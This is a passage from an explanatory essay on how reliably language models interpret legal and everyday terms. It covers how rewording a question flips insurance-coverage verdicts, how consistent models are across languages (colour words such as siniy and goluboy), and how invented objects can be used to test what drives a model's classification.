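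Pattison and colleagues selected the requests in a way that makes such breaches especially hard to study. An automatic check rejected requests for something the rule already allowed, since a model could simply tell the user to go ahead. A reader who goes by the rule's purpose would tell the parent with the wheelchair to go ahead, so that request belongs in the collection only if the wording decides what the rule forbids.

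## How rewording the question changes the verdict

Judge Newsom consulted ChatGPT about "landscaping" because he reasoned that models can predict how ordinary people use a word, since they learn from a "mind-bogglingly enormous amount of raw data", from novels to comment threads. The legal scholars Yonathan Arbel and David Hoffman had already proposed in *Generative Interpretation* (2023) that courts could use models to estimate the ordinary meaning of contract terms, which is how a typical speaker would understand them. But this approach works only if small differences in how a judge words the question don't decide the case.

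### One claim, nine questions

*Prompting from the bench*, by Purushothama, Min, Waldon and Schneider, tested how rewording a question changes a model's verdict, using 138 short scenarios about insurance claims. In an earlier study, more than 1,300 native English speakers in the United States had judged the same scenarios, about 30 per scenario. They could answer "yes", "no" or "can't decide".

In one scenario, Belinda's home insurance covers damage from a sudden, unforeseen flow of water from an internal source, such as a burst pipe. Belinda, a sculptor, fills her upstairs bathtub with paint to dip her sculptures in. The tub cracks, and the paint seeps through the floor and damages her walls. The researchers asked each model about every scenario in nine ways. The table shows shortened versions of the nine questions about Belinda.

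| Question | Answer that means "covered" | Answer that means "not covered" |
|---|---|---|
| Is Belinda covered, yes or no? | Yes | No |
| Is Belinda covered, no or yes? | Yes | No |
| Is Belinda not covered? | No | Yes |
| Do you agree that she is covered? | Yes | No |
| Do you agree that she is not covered? | No | Yes |
| Do you disagree that she is covered? | No | Yes |
| Do you disagree that she is not covered? | Yes | No |
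| Choose: A. covered, B. not covered | A | B |
| Choose: A. not covered, B. covered | B | A |

Someone who thinks the policy doesn't pay for paint should give the answer in the last column every time, which means switching between "yes" and "no". A program that always answered "yes" and always chose the same letter would give the verdict "covered" five times and "not covered" four times, whatever the scenario. The smallest instruction-tuned model in the study, a one-billion-parameter version of Llama, split five to four on 129 of the 138 scenarios.

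The 15 models were the June 2023 version of GPT-4 and 14 open models, ranging from GPT-2 to versions of Llama 3 with 70 billion parameters. To get a model's verdict, the researchers added up the probabilities it gave to different spellings of "yes" as its first token, did the same for "no", and chose the answer with the larger total. They checked this method by reading all 1,242 replies from the 70-billion-parameter base Llama, and it matched a human reader's verdict in 1,217 of them.

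### Models that give almost one answer

Even with the plain yes-or-no question, six of the 15 models gave the same verdict on at least 127 of the 138 scenarios, and three of those gave the same verdict on all 138. Purushothama and colleagues compare them to stopped clocks. In 84 scenarios, a majority of people thought the policy covered the claim, so a model that answers "covered" regardless of the scenario agrees with the majority 61% of the time.

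The study included six base models and an instruction-tuned version of each. The table shows how many of the 138 claims each model accepted when asked the plain question, and how well its probabilities fitted people's answers under whichever of the nine phrasings gave the best fit. A fit of 1 is perfect and 0 is no fit.

| Model pair | "Covered" verdicts, base | "Covered" verdicts, tuned | Best fit, base | Best fit, tuned |
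|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B | 28 | 59 | 0.25 | 0.52 |
| Llama 8B | 80 | 0 | 0.04 | 0.20 |
| Llama 3B | 127 | 53 | 0.03 | 0.06 |
| Llama 1B | 138 | 138 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 70 | 53 | 0.07 | 0.18 |
| Gemma 7B | 39 | 131 | 0.10 | 0.06 |

Tuning made every model's probabilities more spread out. The base OLMo model's probabilities, for example, ranged from 0.19 to 0.56, while the tuned model's covered almost the whole range from 0 to 1. But tuning had no consistent effect on the verdicts. Two models accepted more claims after tuning, three accepted fewer, and one still accepted them all. The fit improved in four pairs, most of all in the largest. The two models in that pair, which have 70 billion parameters each, come from different Llama releases, so something besides tuning may account for part of the gain.

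### How often the verdict survives rewording

Fifteen models each judged 138 scenarios under nine phrasings. The verdict stayed the same across all nine phrasings in only nine of the 2,070 model-scenario pairs, and five of those pairs involved GPT-4.

That headline figure makes GPT-4 look less consistent than it is, because unanimity across nine questions is a demanding standard. A model that gave its usual verdict 90% of the time, independently for each phrasing, would be unanimous on only 39% of scenarios (0.9⁹). GPT-4 gave the same verdict under at least seven of the nine phrasings for 125 of the 138 scenarios. Overall, 82% of its answers matched its majority verdict for the scenario. The lowest possible figure is 56%, because a majority of nine answers is at least five.

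Four of the nine phrasings also produced 67% of the minority verdicts: the two questions with "disagree", the one about agreeing that someone is not covered, and the first of the two multiple-choice versions. When the researchers left those four out, the verdicts were unanimous in 699 of the 2,070 combinations of model and scenario, and in 92 of GPT-4's 138. GPT-4 therefore still changed its verdict at least once on a third of the scenarios, even though the five remaining questions were fairly ordinary.

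The study has no human figures to compare with these, because people answered only one version of the question. They might have disagreed about the other versions too. A "yes" to "Is Belinda not covered?" is ambiguous, and Purushothama and colleagues accept that people also find it hard to disagree with a negative statement. The multiple-choice and "do you agree" questions are easier to defend as tests. Replacing "do you agree that she is covered" with "do you agree that she is not covered" changed the share of "covered" verdicts by 44 percentage points in the largest base Llama and by 46 in its tuned counterpart. A lawyer could ask either question in good faith, but could also try several and report the one that helped, which critics call "prompt shopping".

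### Fitting the model to the human share

To compare a model with people, the researchers needed a number for how far it leaned towards one answer. They used the difference between the two answer probabilities:

Δ = p(covered) − p(not covered)

Δ is 1 when the model puts all its probability on "covered", −1 when it puts all of it on "not covered", and 0 when the two are equal. If a model puts 0.55 on "yes", 0.25 on "no" and 0.20 on other words, Δ is 0.30. Evasive models distort Δ less than they distort the share of "yes" among yes-or-no answers. The evasive model described earlier, with 0.14 on "yes" and 0.06 on "no", has a "yes" share of 70% but a Δ of only 0.08.

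The researchers assumed that Δ and the share of people who said "covered" lie on a straight line. If the model's leaning reproduced the human split exactly, the line would be

share = 0.5 + 0.5Δ

They then let the data determine the line's slope and height. For GPT-4 and the plain question, the slope was 0.26 and the line reached 50% at Δ = −0.25, so the fitted line is approximately

share = 0.565 + 0.26Δ

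When GPT-4 put all its probability on "covered", the line predicts that about 82% of people agreed. When it put all its probability on "not covered", about 30% of people still thought the policy paid. GPT-4's probabilities were therefore much more extreme than the split in people's opinions.

R² is the proportion of the variation in the human shares that the line accounts for. An R² of 0 means that the line does no better than predicting the average share for every scenario. GPT-4 reached 0.60 and the tuned 70-billion-parameter Llama reached 0.52, while no other model got above 0.27. The researchers also used the line to predict whether most people would say "covered". With GPT-4's probabilities, the prediction was right for 83% of scenarios, while always predicting "covered" would have been right for 61%.

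Both of GPT-4's figures are generous, because they come from the best of the nine phrasings and the researchers set the cut-off at −0.25 after looking at the human answers. A user who asks GPT-4 a question gets a yes or a no without any such cut-off. On the other hand, a share based on 30 people can easily differ by nine percentage points from the share in the whole population, so even a model that predicted public opinion perfectly would not have reached an R² of 1.

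Some phrasings reversed the relationship between model and human judgments. With one of the negated questions, the tuned 70-billion-parameter Llama leaned further towards "not covered" as the share of people who said "covered" rose, as one would expect if it often overlooked the "not" and answered the opposite question.

Belinda's claim was one of GPT-4's worst misses. Its Δ was 0.85, for which the line predicts that 79% of people would accept the claim, but only 17% did. The researchers' prompt may have caused some of what they present as a drastic difference in judgment. It told GPT-4 to consider just how ordinary speakers would understand "internal source", while the people answered the broader question of whether the policy covered the claim. A cracked bathtub is plainly an internal source, but the claim is doubtful because paint isn't water. GPT-4 may have given a reasonable answer to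 the narrower question.

### Two thousand paraphrases and two gaps

The legal scholar Jonathan Choi's 2025 study *Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models Are Unreliable Judges* sampled many wordings instead of designing a few, so it is less open to the objection that nobody would ask a court's question in the most awkward of these nine ways. Choi took five contract disputes that Arbel and Hoffman had used as examples, had a model, Claude 3.5, write 2,000 paraphrases of each, and measured how the probability divided between the two possible readings. *Prompting from the bench* summarises his results as showing that the answers depended considerably on the wording, across different models, training methods and ways of processing the output. If 30% of the paraphrases of a question lead to the minority reading, a judge who happens to write one of them gets the opposite answer from a colleague who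 writes one of the others, and has no way of noticing.

A weakness of Choi's method is that the paraphrases sometimes changed more than the style. A rewritten contract question can differ in substance, and then a different answer may be correct. Purushothama and colleagues kept the content fixed but gave up the natural variety in wording. Both studies found that wording matters, and because their weaknesses are opposite, together they are better evidence than either alone.

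Judges could ask a question in hundreds of ways and take the average. That would protect them from an unlucky wording, but the average would still depend on which wordings they included. The program that always says "yes" would give a "covered" verdict on four of the table's seven yes-or-no questions, but on all three that remain if a judge left out every question with a "not" or a "disagree".

Waldon, Schneider and colleagues (2025) argue in *Large Language Models for Legal Interpretation?* that judges should not ask chatbots directly what a legal text means. They took the two questions that Judge Newsom had put to chatbots, about "landscaping" and about whether a robber who threatens someone with a gun has "physically restrained" them, and changed the prompts slightly until the models gave the opposite answers. This shows that a small change in wording can reverse the answer, perhaps without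 the user intending it. It doesn't show how often that happens, because the researchers were looking for changes that would reverse the answers.

Their larger objection is to Newsom's reason for trusting models, his assumption that a model that has read billions of sentences can report how people use a word in them. Using a word and describing its use are different skills. *Speaking of Language* gives the example of five-year-olds, who form regular plurals without knowing what a noun is. When a chatbot explains "landscaping", it may be drawing mainly on dictionaries, textbooks and online arguments about words, and much less on how gardeners and their customers talk. Waldon and colleagues suggest that judges ask a model for arguments on both sides, which they can check, and reach the verdict themselves.

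Grimmelmann, Sobel and Stein (2026) raise two objections in *Generative Misinterpretation*. The first, the reliability gap, is that small changes to a prompt or a system can flip the result. The second, the epistemic gap, is that nobody has shown that a model's output measures ordinary meaning at all, and even a perfectly consistent result could fail to measure it. In their view, Arbel and Hoffman's precise readings of a model's probabilities help with the reliability gap but leave open why those probabilities should measure meaning. The nine phrasings test reliability, and the comparison with Δ tests whether the output measures what people think.

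### The case for asking anyway

Supporters of the method reply that critics compare models with perfection instead of with the alternative, a judge's own intuition. Arbel and Hoffman cite research on "false consensus bias", in which laypeople and judges interpreted contracts and tended to overestimate how many others shared their reading. They discuss an insurer that refused to pay a fertiliser company for a burglary because the policy required marks made by tools, and the burglars had left tyre marks but no tool marks. A judge who finds the meaning of that wording obvious may wrongly assume that customers do too.

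A study by Martínez, which *Prompting from the bench* also reports, compared models with courts directly. It took terms from decided American cases and asked judges, lawyers, laypeople and models about them. GPT-4 agreed with the majority of laypeople on 78% of the items, and on 83% of those with a clear majority. Martínez concluded that, under controlled conditions, models can match the consensus at least as often as courts do. Purushothama and colleagues found almost the same accuracy but concluded that judges should not rely on a tool that is wrong about a fifth of the time and does not reliably indicate when it is wrong. Martínez and Purushothama's group disagree largely about whether the tool would replace a judge's guess or a survey.

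*Generative Gap Filling* (2026), written by supporters, reanalyses Choi's data. On average, the answers of GPT-4.1, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro differed from the average human answer by 19.7 to 24.1 percentage points. The typical individual in Choi's survey differed from it by 21 to 23 points, so a model was about as good a guide to public opinion as a randomly chosen member of the public.

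That is a fair reply if the alternative is one judge, but a weak one if it is a survey. Individual errors largely cancel out in a group, so if a typical person is 22 points from the average, the mean of 30 people will be only about four points away (22/√30). Asking one model 30 times doesn't help in the same way, because it has the same bias each time. Asking several models helps only if they err in different directions, and *Generative Gap Filling* reports that models differ from one another much less than people do. The paper presents this convergence, found across model families, settings and prompt variations, as a sign of reliability, but whether it is also a sign of accuracy depends on the answer the models converge on.

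The paper also cites a simulation by Johannes Kruse that accurately reproduced 2,835 people's answers about ordinary meaning, the same number of people as in Tobia's survey of vehicles. *The Generative Reasonable Person* adds evidence from nearly 10,000 simulated decisions, in which models reproduced patterns from three published studies of how laypeople judge legal questions, including some that textbooks get wrong. When judging negligence, for instance, both people and models gave more weight to whether others behave the same way than to costs and benefits.

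### Why the rule-violation experiments look better

These results seem hard to reconcile with those on guide dogs and noisy parrots, where Nunes and colleagues found a median correlation with people of about 0.91. Squaring their correlations to get R² gives about 0.83 for the median and 0.60 for the lowest, GPT-5 Mini's 0.775. The best R² in the insurance study was also 0.60.

Much of the difference probably comes from the cases. Half of the restaurant customers are easy cases like Joe and Steve, and getting those right contributes a lot to a high correlation. The insurance scenarios depend on whether a term applies in a doubtful case, such as whether a satellite navigation system is a car "accessory", so they resemble a test with many more customers like Derek and Bill.

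The effects of text and purpose are also averages over several rules, and averaging hides errors that matter to a judge deciding a single case. Suppose people rate a breach of the text alone at 4.5 out of 7 for each of four rules, and a model rates the four cases 6.5, 2.5, 6 and 3. The model's average is also 4.5, so it appears to match people exactly, but it is 1.5 to 2 points off on every rule.

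The studies also asked different questions. Nunes and colleagues varied the system prompt and the rating scale, but they did not ask models whether they disagreed that Derek had not broken the rule. Their models were commercial chatbots or large open models, most of them newer than GPT-4. In the insurance study by Purushothama and colleagues, seven of the 15 models were base models, which are not built to answer questions, and one of the 15, GPT-2, dates from 2019. Purushothama and colleagues deliberately chose models with little further training to test the claim that training on a great deal of text is enough. Their results count against that claim, but they are weaker evidence about a chatbot that has had months of further training and can reason before it answers.

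Nobody seems to have measured how much each difference contributes. Researchers could find out by testing the same models on the guide-dog vignettes with the nine phrasings and on the insurance scenarios with the rating scale.

### Models that reason first

The closest thing to a replication on a newer model is *Sense and Sensitivity* (2026), by Petersen, Purushothama and Schneider. They collected new human judgments on scenarios based on the same insurance material and tested GPT-5 with and without its reasoning mode, using fewer phrasings than the earlier study. According to *Prompting from the bench*, GPT-5 with reasoning was relatively robust to rewording, but its agreement with people was still lacking. Reasoning therefore seems to have reduced sensitivity to wording much more than it reduced disagreement with people.

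Models that reason before answering can still give unstable answers to legal questions. *Prompting from the bench* cites a study by Blair-Stanek and Van Durme in which commercial models with a reasoning step read case summaries and predicted which side should win. Their answers sometimes changed even when the model and the prompt stayed the same. In *Too Fast, Too Shallow* (2026), 19 models, including reasoning models, judged arguments about constitutional law in about 196,000 trials and labelled fewer than 70% correctly. Logically irrelevant features influenced them heavily, and some medium-sized open models without reasoning outperformed the open reasoning models and GPT-4o. Because that test had correct answers, its failures are clearer than a disagreement about paint, but it measures a different skill from knowing how people use a word.

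Reasoning may also be a drawback where people disagree. In *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?*, Ni, Fan and colleagues (2026) warn against replacing human annotators with reasoning models when the disagreements themselves matter, as they do when a court wants to know whether a term is unclear.

Models' answers can differ from people's even when the two broadly agree. *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (September 2026) compared people's and models' answers to 25 difficult legal questions about what is reasonable. The models' answers were usually within the range of human ones but varied less, and they appeared to favour governments and companies more. For each question, the researchers estimated the chance that a randomly chosen model answer would be higher than a randomly chosen human one, which is 50% if neither side tends to be higher. The difference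 was statistically significant on 19 of the 25 questions but extreme on only four, including one about the detention of immigrants, where that chance was 94%.

Rewording a question would not expose a consistent bias of that kind, because the model would give much the same answer each time. To detect it, someone has to survey people about the disputed term itself, and the cost of such surveys is one of the main reasons for asking a model instead.

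## The same concept and the same rule in different languages

If two English phrasings of a question mean the same thing, a chatbot should give them the same answer. A judge who asks the question in French instead also rewords it, but a different verdict is not always a fault, because the French words may apply to a different set of cases than the English ones.

Colour words are the usual example. English speakers call both a navy coat and a clear sky "blue", but Russian speakers call the coat *siniy* and the sky *goluboy*, and have no everyday word for both. According to *Not All Color Categories Are Equally Stable* (2026), the best examples of colour words in more than 110 languages cluster near typical white, black, red, green, yellow and blue, while the boundaries vary with language and culture.

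Two people can also agree about how similar ordinary containers are and disagree about which are bottles and which are jars. In 1999, the psychologist Barbara Malt and colleagues found that speakers of English, Spanish and Chinese divided common containers among names quite differently but largely agreed about which ones were similar. *Semantic categories of artifacts and animals reflect efficient coding* (2019) uses a larger set of 192 pictures, named by Dutch and French speakers, and cites another study that found only minor differences between languages in how similar containers seem to people.

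A model should apply a translated rule the same way in every language. A city with two official languages can't admit cyclists who read the French sign and turn away those who read the English one. But a translated word may not cover the same things as the original. A model that calls a sky-blue car "blue" in English should not call it *siniy* in Russian, because *siniy* means dark blue and light blue is *goluboy*. If a car park reserves a row for blue cars, its Russian sign needs both words. Using only *siniy* would change the rule by excluding light-blue cars.

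### Measuring agreement between languages

Lim, Aji and Cohn (2025), in *Language-Specific Latent Process Hinders Cross-Lingual Performance*, measure cross-lingual consistency by giving a model the same multiple-choice questions in two languages. They rank the options for each question by the probability the model gives them, and then calculate the correlation between the two sets of ranks. For a single question with *n* options, if *d* is the difference between an option's two ranks, this correlation (Spearman's) is

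ρ = 1 − 6Σ*d*² / (*n*(*n*² − 1))

Suppose the question is which of four objects is most clearly a vehicle, and a model ranks them as follows.

| Object | English | French | German |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bicycle | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Skateboard | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| Wheelchair | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Toy car | 4 | 4 | 2 |

Between English and French, Σ*d*² is 2 and the consistency is 0.8. Between English and German, Σ*d*² is 8 and the consistency is only 0.2. Yet the model chooses the bicycle in English and German, and the skateboard in French. So consistency alone doesn't show whether two languages give the same verdict. In practice, Lim and colleagues combine the ranks from all the questions and average the result over all pairs of languages.

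A model can also be consistent by making the same mistakes in every language, and a model that makes any mistakes can be perfectly consistent only by repeating them. Lim and colleagues measure this as negative transfer, the share of a model's wrong answers in one language that it also gives in another. For the smallest Qwen 2.5 model they tested, with three billion parameters, the share was 44% on a test of general knowledge. The model answered about 52% of the questions wrongly, and each question had three wrong options, so about 17% would have matched if its errors in different languages were unrelated. Some of the excess may come from wrong options that are tempting in any language.

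Repeated mistakes are harder to notice with vague words because there is no answer key. A model that applied the English boundary of "blue" to *siniy*, the Russian word for dark blue, would consistently call a light blue sky *siniy*, when the usual Russian word is *goluboy*.

### What a model shares between languages

A language model turns each piece of text into a long list of numbers, called its representation, which the model's layers revise one after another. If "vehicle" and its French counterpart have matching representations, what the model has learned about one can carry over to the other.

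Peng and Søgaard (2024), in *Concept Space Alignment in Multilingual LLMs*, tested how well representations of the same concept match across languages, using 4,397 concepts, seven languages and ten models, including versions of Llama 2. They used 3,000 concepts to find the rotation that best maps another language's representations onto the English ones. They then applied the rotation to the remaining concepts and checked whether the nearest English representation was the right one. With one way of extracting representations from the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2, it was right for 63% of abstract concepts and 50% of physical ones in French, but only about 2% of either in Thai. Abstract concepts may have done better only because of how common the words are.

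Peng and Søgaard took their concepts from dictionaries whose entries were already matched across languages. Their test can show that a model pairs the French word for "lizard" with the English one, but not whether it applies both words to the same animals.

Colours are useful for comparing concepts across languages because researchers can describe the same shade in many of them. In *Probing the Geometry of Color Representations in Multilingual Language Models*, Loyola, Marrese-Taylor and Hoyos-Idrobo (2026) gave six open models human-written colour descriptions, such as "dark green", and tested whether colours that lie close together in a model's English representations also do so in its representations for other languages. On a scale where 1 means an identical pattern, agreement ranged from 0.15 to 0.7. It was highest in the early layers and fell towards the final ones, where the model chooses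 its words. Agreement with a standard map of how similar colours look to people was much weaker, between 0 and 0.2. The models therefore share some knowledge of colour words across languages, but they don't share much of a map of colours as people see them.

Lim and colleagues looked for the source of inconsistency in those middle and final layers. They used the logit lens, which applies the model's last step, turning representations into word probabilities, to earlier layers, to compare how strongly a model favoured answers in English and in the language of the question. In the middle layers, the smaller Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5 models favoured English, while the larger ones favoured the question's language.

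Models that favoured the language of the question tended to be less consistent, but the correlation varied widely. For the 32-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5, it was −0.9 on a commonsense test in ten languages and 0 on a reading test in 122 languages.

Correlations alone can't show that language-specific processing causes inconsistency, so Lim and colleagues also altered the models' internal activity. They calculated the average difference between a model's activity on English questions and on the same questions in another language, then added it while the model worked on questions in the other language. The smallest Gemma 2 model became more accurate and more consistent with English, and subtracting the difference made it worse. The larger models gained less. In the largest Qwen model, the intervention could raise consistency while lowering accuracy. Lim and colleagues warn against using such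 methods beyond reasoning tasks, since pushing a model towards English may reinforce cultural and linguistic biases.

### Training a model to agree with itself

Liu, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Training Language Models for Crosslingual Consistency*, trained models directly for consistency, without giving them any correct answers. For each question, their method takes the probability that the original model gives an answer in one language and the probability that it gives the translated answer to the translated question. The new model learns to match the combination of the two:

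new probability ∝ own-language probability × (translated probability)^β

The setting β determines how much weight the other language gets. The researchers tried the method on nine models with 3 to 14 billion parameters and on three tests. The table shows the gains, in percentage points, for five of these models after training on English and one other language at a time.

| Test | Gain in consistency | Gain in accuracy outside English |
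|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 4.8 to 12.6 | 0.5 to 8.5 |
| Commonsense | 4.6 to 9.1 | 1.3 to 4.7 |
| Simple facts | 12.3 to 16.7 | 12.2 to 17.6 |

After training on 390 questions about microeconomics, the 14-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 was also 10 to 11 points more consistent on anatomy, genetics and mathematics.

Multiplying probabilities raises accuracy because it gives more weight to the language in which the model is more confident. On the general knowledge test, the Qwen model was usually more confident when it was right, so the product tended to favor the better answer. With a vague word, the right answer can differ between languages, so greater confidence in one language doesn't make its answer right for the other. Suppose a model calls a sky-blue car "blue" with probability 0.95 in English and *siniy* with probability 0.20 in Russian, which is reasonable in both languages, and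 the training data translate "blue" as *siniy*. With β at 1, the product is 0.95 × 0.20 = 0.19 for yes and 0.05 × 0.80 = 0.04 for no, so the target for yes in both languages is 0.19/0.23, or 83%. A model that matches this target is perfectly consistent across the two languages but uses the Russian word incorrectly.

Developers can also choose which language's answers change more. Training with equal weights for English and Swahili lowered English accuracy by 4.8 points and raised Swahili accuracy by 2.3. Weights that kept the English answers nearly fixed raised Swahili accuracy by 4.2 points without lowering English accuracy, but the training changed 54% of the Swahili answers. That trade-off is worthwhile for factual questions, but for questions about what a word covers, it would teach the model to apply English categories to Swahili words. Liu and colleagues caution that strict consistency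 could erase legitimate differences between languages and cultures.

### From facts to boundaries

Almost all the evidence on consistency comes from questions with right answers. Lim and colleagues tested reading, general knowledge and commonsense, and Liu and colleagues tested general knowledge, commonsense and facts. Xing, He and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Knowledge-based Cross-lingual Inconsistency in Large Language Models*, asked about facts in 12 languages. GPT-3.5 said in English and Spanish that Lionel Messi played for Paris Saint-Germain, then the correct answer, but said in Chinese and Japanese that he played for Barcelona. Researchers can count every difference like this as a failure because at least one answer must be wrong. They can't do the same with *siniy*, because a model can correctly call a light blue object "blue" in English and say in Russian that it isn't *siniy*.

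The closest test of word boundaries is now old. In *Large language models predict human sensory judgments across six modalities* (Marjieh, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2023), GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 named 330 colours in English and Russian. The models read each colour as a code and chose from a list of 15 names, while 103 English speakers and 51 Russian speakers saw the colours on a screen and chose from the same lists. The table shows, for each Russian name, how many of the 330 colours were given that name most often.

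| Russian name | GPT-4 | People |
|---|---|---|
| *Siniy* (blue) | 18 | 29 |
| *Goluboy* (light blue) | 33 | 26 |
| *Fioletovy* (violet) | 27 | 32 |
| *Lilovy* (lilac) | 20 | 18 |

GPT-4 separated the two Russian blues, but it used *goluboy* for more colours than people did and *siniy* for fewer. The separation came partly from the design, because both words were on the list the researchers got by asking GPT-4 for 15 basic colours. The boundary GPT-4 drew between them is better evidence of how it uses the words. On a scale where 1 means identical groupings and 0 means chance, GPT-4's groupings matched people's at 0.59 in English and 0.54 in Russian. Two groups of English speakers in separate experiments matched each other at about 0.75.

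In *Color Names in Vision-Language Models*, Gomez-Villa, Hernández-Cámara and colleagues (2025) gave images of colours to six models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The models agreed with people on 83% to 100% of 111 typical colours, but agreed with computer models of human naming on only 64% to 83% of a full set of 330, which includes many shades between categories. The researchers also compared nine languages and found severe imbalances in favour of English and Chinese. A model with few colour words in a language can't reproduce the distinctions that speakers of that language make.

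Objects would be a closer analogy to vehicles than colours are. *Everybody Likes to Sleep* (Kučerová and List, 2025) links 17 collections of names that people gave to objects, covering 30 languages. Researchers could use them to compare models with speakers of each language.

### Dilemmas and election questions

Moral dilemmas resemble vague rules more than factual questions do, because people disagree about the answers. The largest comparison, *Language Model Alignment in Multilingual Trolley Problems* (2024), gave 19 models variations on the choice of whom to save in more than 100 languages and compared their answers with 40 million human responses. Most models did not agree strongly with people, but their level of agreement was about the same in widely used and less used languages. *Decoding Multilingual Moral Preferences* (2024) used dilemmas about self-driving cars and found that the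 same model's preferences varied with the language of the prompt. Both findings can hold, because a model can be equally far from people's answers in two languages and still answer differently in each.

Translation errors don't seem to explain such differences. *One Model, Many Morals* (2025) included judgments that people had given in their own languages, and models still agreed best with people in English. In *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025), by contrast, a Chinese reasoning model put social responsibility and professional duty above kindness and autonomy in both English and Chinese.

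A model can receive a dilemma in one language and reason about it in another. Li, Kang and De Bie (2026), in *Untangling Input Language from Reasoning Language*, varied the two separately in 13 models, using English and Chinese. The language of the reasoning accounted for about twice as much of the variation in verdicts as the language of the dilemma. The usual test changes both together, so it can miss effects that cancel out. For example, if a Chinese dilemma raised the share of yes answers by ten points and Chinese reasoning lowered it by ten, the test would show no difference. It missed a dependence on language in four of the nine models that Li and colleagues checked for this.

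Language may also affect whether a model gives a verdict at all. *Cross-Lingual Response Consistency in Large Language Models* (Baluta, 2026) examines 216 replies collected from Claude Sonnet 4.6 in April 2026, using 12 prompts run three times each in English, French, Romanian, Spanish, Italian and German. One prompt was "They said it would be better if we didn't come. What should we do?", which leaves open who "they" are. In German, the model asked for clarification all three times before giving any advice. In Italian and Romanian, it went straight to practical advice. The paper contradicts itself about Spanish, saying in one place that the model silently chose a reading and in another that it set out several readings and asked for more context.

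Baluta attributes the pattern to German norms of precise communication, but three runs are too few to support that. If the model asked for clarification half the time in every language, there would be a 55% chance that it asked in all three runs in at least one of the six languages. Baluta was also the only person to rate the replies, and had no answers from ordinary speakers to compare them with. All six languages are European and well represented in training data.

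Another of Baluta's prompts produced the opposite problem, too little variation. When asked in Romanian how to honour an elderly relative who had died, the model mentioned no Romanian Orthodox customs, such as the memorial service called *parastas*.

Content moderation comes closest to being one rule applied in many languages. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025) uses 3,121 English Wikipedia pages, translated into Chinese, to test moderation on the same content in both languages. *DSA, AIA, and LLMs* (2025) reports how often Microsoft's chatbot Copilot blocked questions about elections. The rate ranged from 93% in English to 23% in Greek for European Union elections, and from 96% in English to 20% in German for US elections.

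A gap of this size is hard to defend, unlike a difference over *siniy*, because a question about an election is about an election in any language. But a separate filter could be responsible, so the gap may be weak evidence of how the model itself interprets a rule. The researchers could not tell whether the cause was a lack of data, a technical oversight or a decision by Microsoft. A lack of data is unlikely to explain the low rate in German, which has more native speakers in the European Union than any other language.

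## Invented things as tests of what drives classification

When a model classifies a bicycle as a vehicle, it may do so because of the wheels, the rider, or how often the training data mention bicycles and vehicles together. Researchers can separate these explanations by describing an invented thing and changing one feature at a time, such as its appearance, function, origin, material, or what its maker intended. If the verdict changes, that feature is responsible. Rewording or translating the question can't separate the explanations, because the bicycle stays the same. The guide-dog vignettes applied the same logic to the wording and purpose of a rule.

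### Is a morvet a vehicle?

Suppose a prompt describes an invented device, the "morvet", as a waist-high frame with a motor. It moves on legs or wheels (appearance), carries a parcel or a person (function), and was built as a stage prop or as transport (intention). Combining these options gives eight descriptions. The table gives invented figures for a model that answers "Is a morvet a vehicle?" 100 times for each description, each in a new conversation.

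| Moves on | Carries | Built as | "Yes" answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legs | Parcel | Stage prop | 5% |
| Wheels | Parcel | Stage prop | 15% |
| Legs | Person | Stage prop | 35% |
| Wheels | Person | Stage prop | 50% |
| Legs | Parcel | Transport | 20% |
| Wheels | Parcel | Transport | 30% |
| Legs | Person | Transport | 70% |
| Wheels | Person | Transport | 95% |

Regression finds the weights that best predict the last column from the other three:

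share = *b*₀ + *b*₁ × wheels + *b*₂ × person + *b*₃ × transport

Each feature counts as 1 if the morvet has it and 0 if not. Because the table contains every combination once, each weight is the average for the morvets with that feature minus the average for those without it. The four morvets that carry a person average 62.5% and the four that carry a parcel average 17.5%, so carrying a person has a weight of 45 points. Being built as transport has a weight of 27.5 points, and having wheels, 15 points. With 100 answers per description, chance will rarely shift a weight by more than seven points.

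The formula predicts −3.75% for the stage prop that has legs and carries a parcel, which is impossible. Logistic regression avoids this by fitting the logarithm of the odds, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), instead of the share *p*. A weight of 1.1 triples the odds of a yes, which raises a share of 50% to 75% but a share of 5% only to about 14%. The formula also assumes that each feature always adds the same amount, but in the table, being built as transport adds 40 points if the morvet carries a person and 15 if it carries a parcel. Researchers can capture this with an extra term that equals 1 only when both features are present.

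The training data contains no answer to whether a morvet is a vehicle, so the model can't be repeating a remembered one. But a morvet described as a motorised frame on wheels that carries a person is much like a mobility scooter, and the model may give the answer it learned for scooters. Unusual combinations of features, such as a stage prop that moves on legs and carries a person, make this less likely. Researchers can also ask the model, in a separate conversation, which known object a morvet most resembles.

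The invented name can also influence the answer. Calling the device a "trambler" would suggest a tram. Even a standard nonsense word may be familiar to a model, as Misra, Rayz and Ettinger (2022) acknowledge about "wug" in *COMPS*. Child psychologists have used the word for decades, it appears on Wikipedia, and pictures usually show a wug as a bird. When Misra and colleagues replaced their nonsense words with randomly generated ones, the models kept the same preference 80% of the time on average.

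### The raccoon and the coffeepot

Evidence of how people answer questions of this kind comes mainly from two experiments published in 1989. In one, the psychologist Frank Keil told children stories about doctors who operate on something until it looks like something else. In a demonstration of the study by JoVE, a publisher of science videos, the doctors put a sack of smelly stuff into a raccoon to make it like a skunk. They also saw off a coffeepot's handle and spout, cut a window in the pot and fill it with bird food. The child then says whether the animal is a raccoon or a skunk, and whether the object is a coffeepot or a birdfeeder.

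Children of all ages thought the manufactured objects had changed into something else. Kindergartners tended to think the same of the animals, but fourth-graders said the animals remained what they were. Older children therefore gave appearance less weight in classifying an animal than in classifying a coffeepot.

*Children's and adults' ability to generalize properties to novel objects* (Asplin, 1998) pointed out that Keil's interviewer knew the study's hypotheses. The published interviews about animals also tended to be longer than those about objects, so the children may have had more chances to reconsider their answers about animals. Asplin repeated the study with 15 seven-year-olds, 15 ten-year-olds and 15 adults, using a fixed script and an interviewer who did not know the hypotheses, and found the same pattern. Most seven-year-olds said everything had changed, while ten-year-olds and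 adults often said the animals and plants had not.

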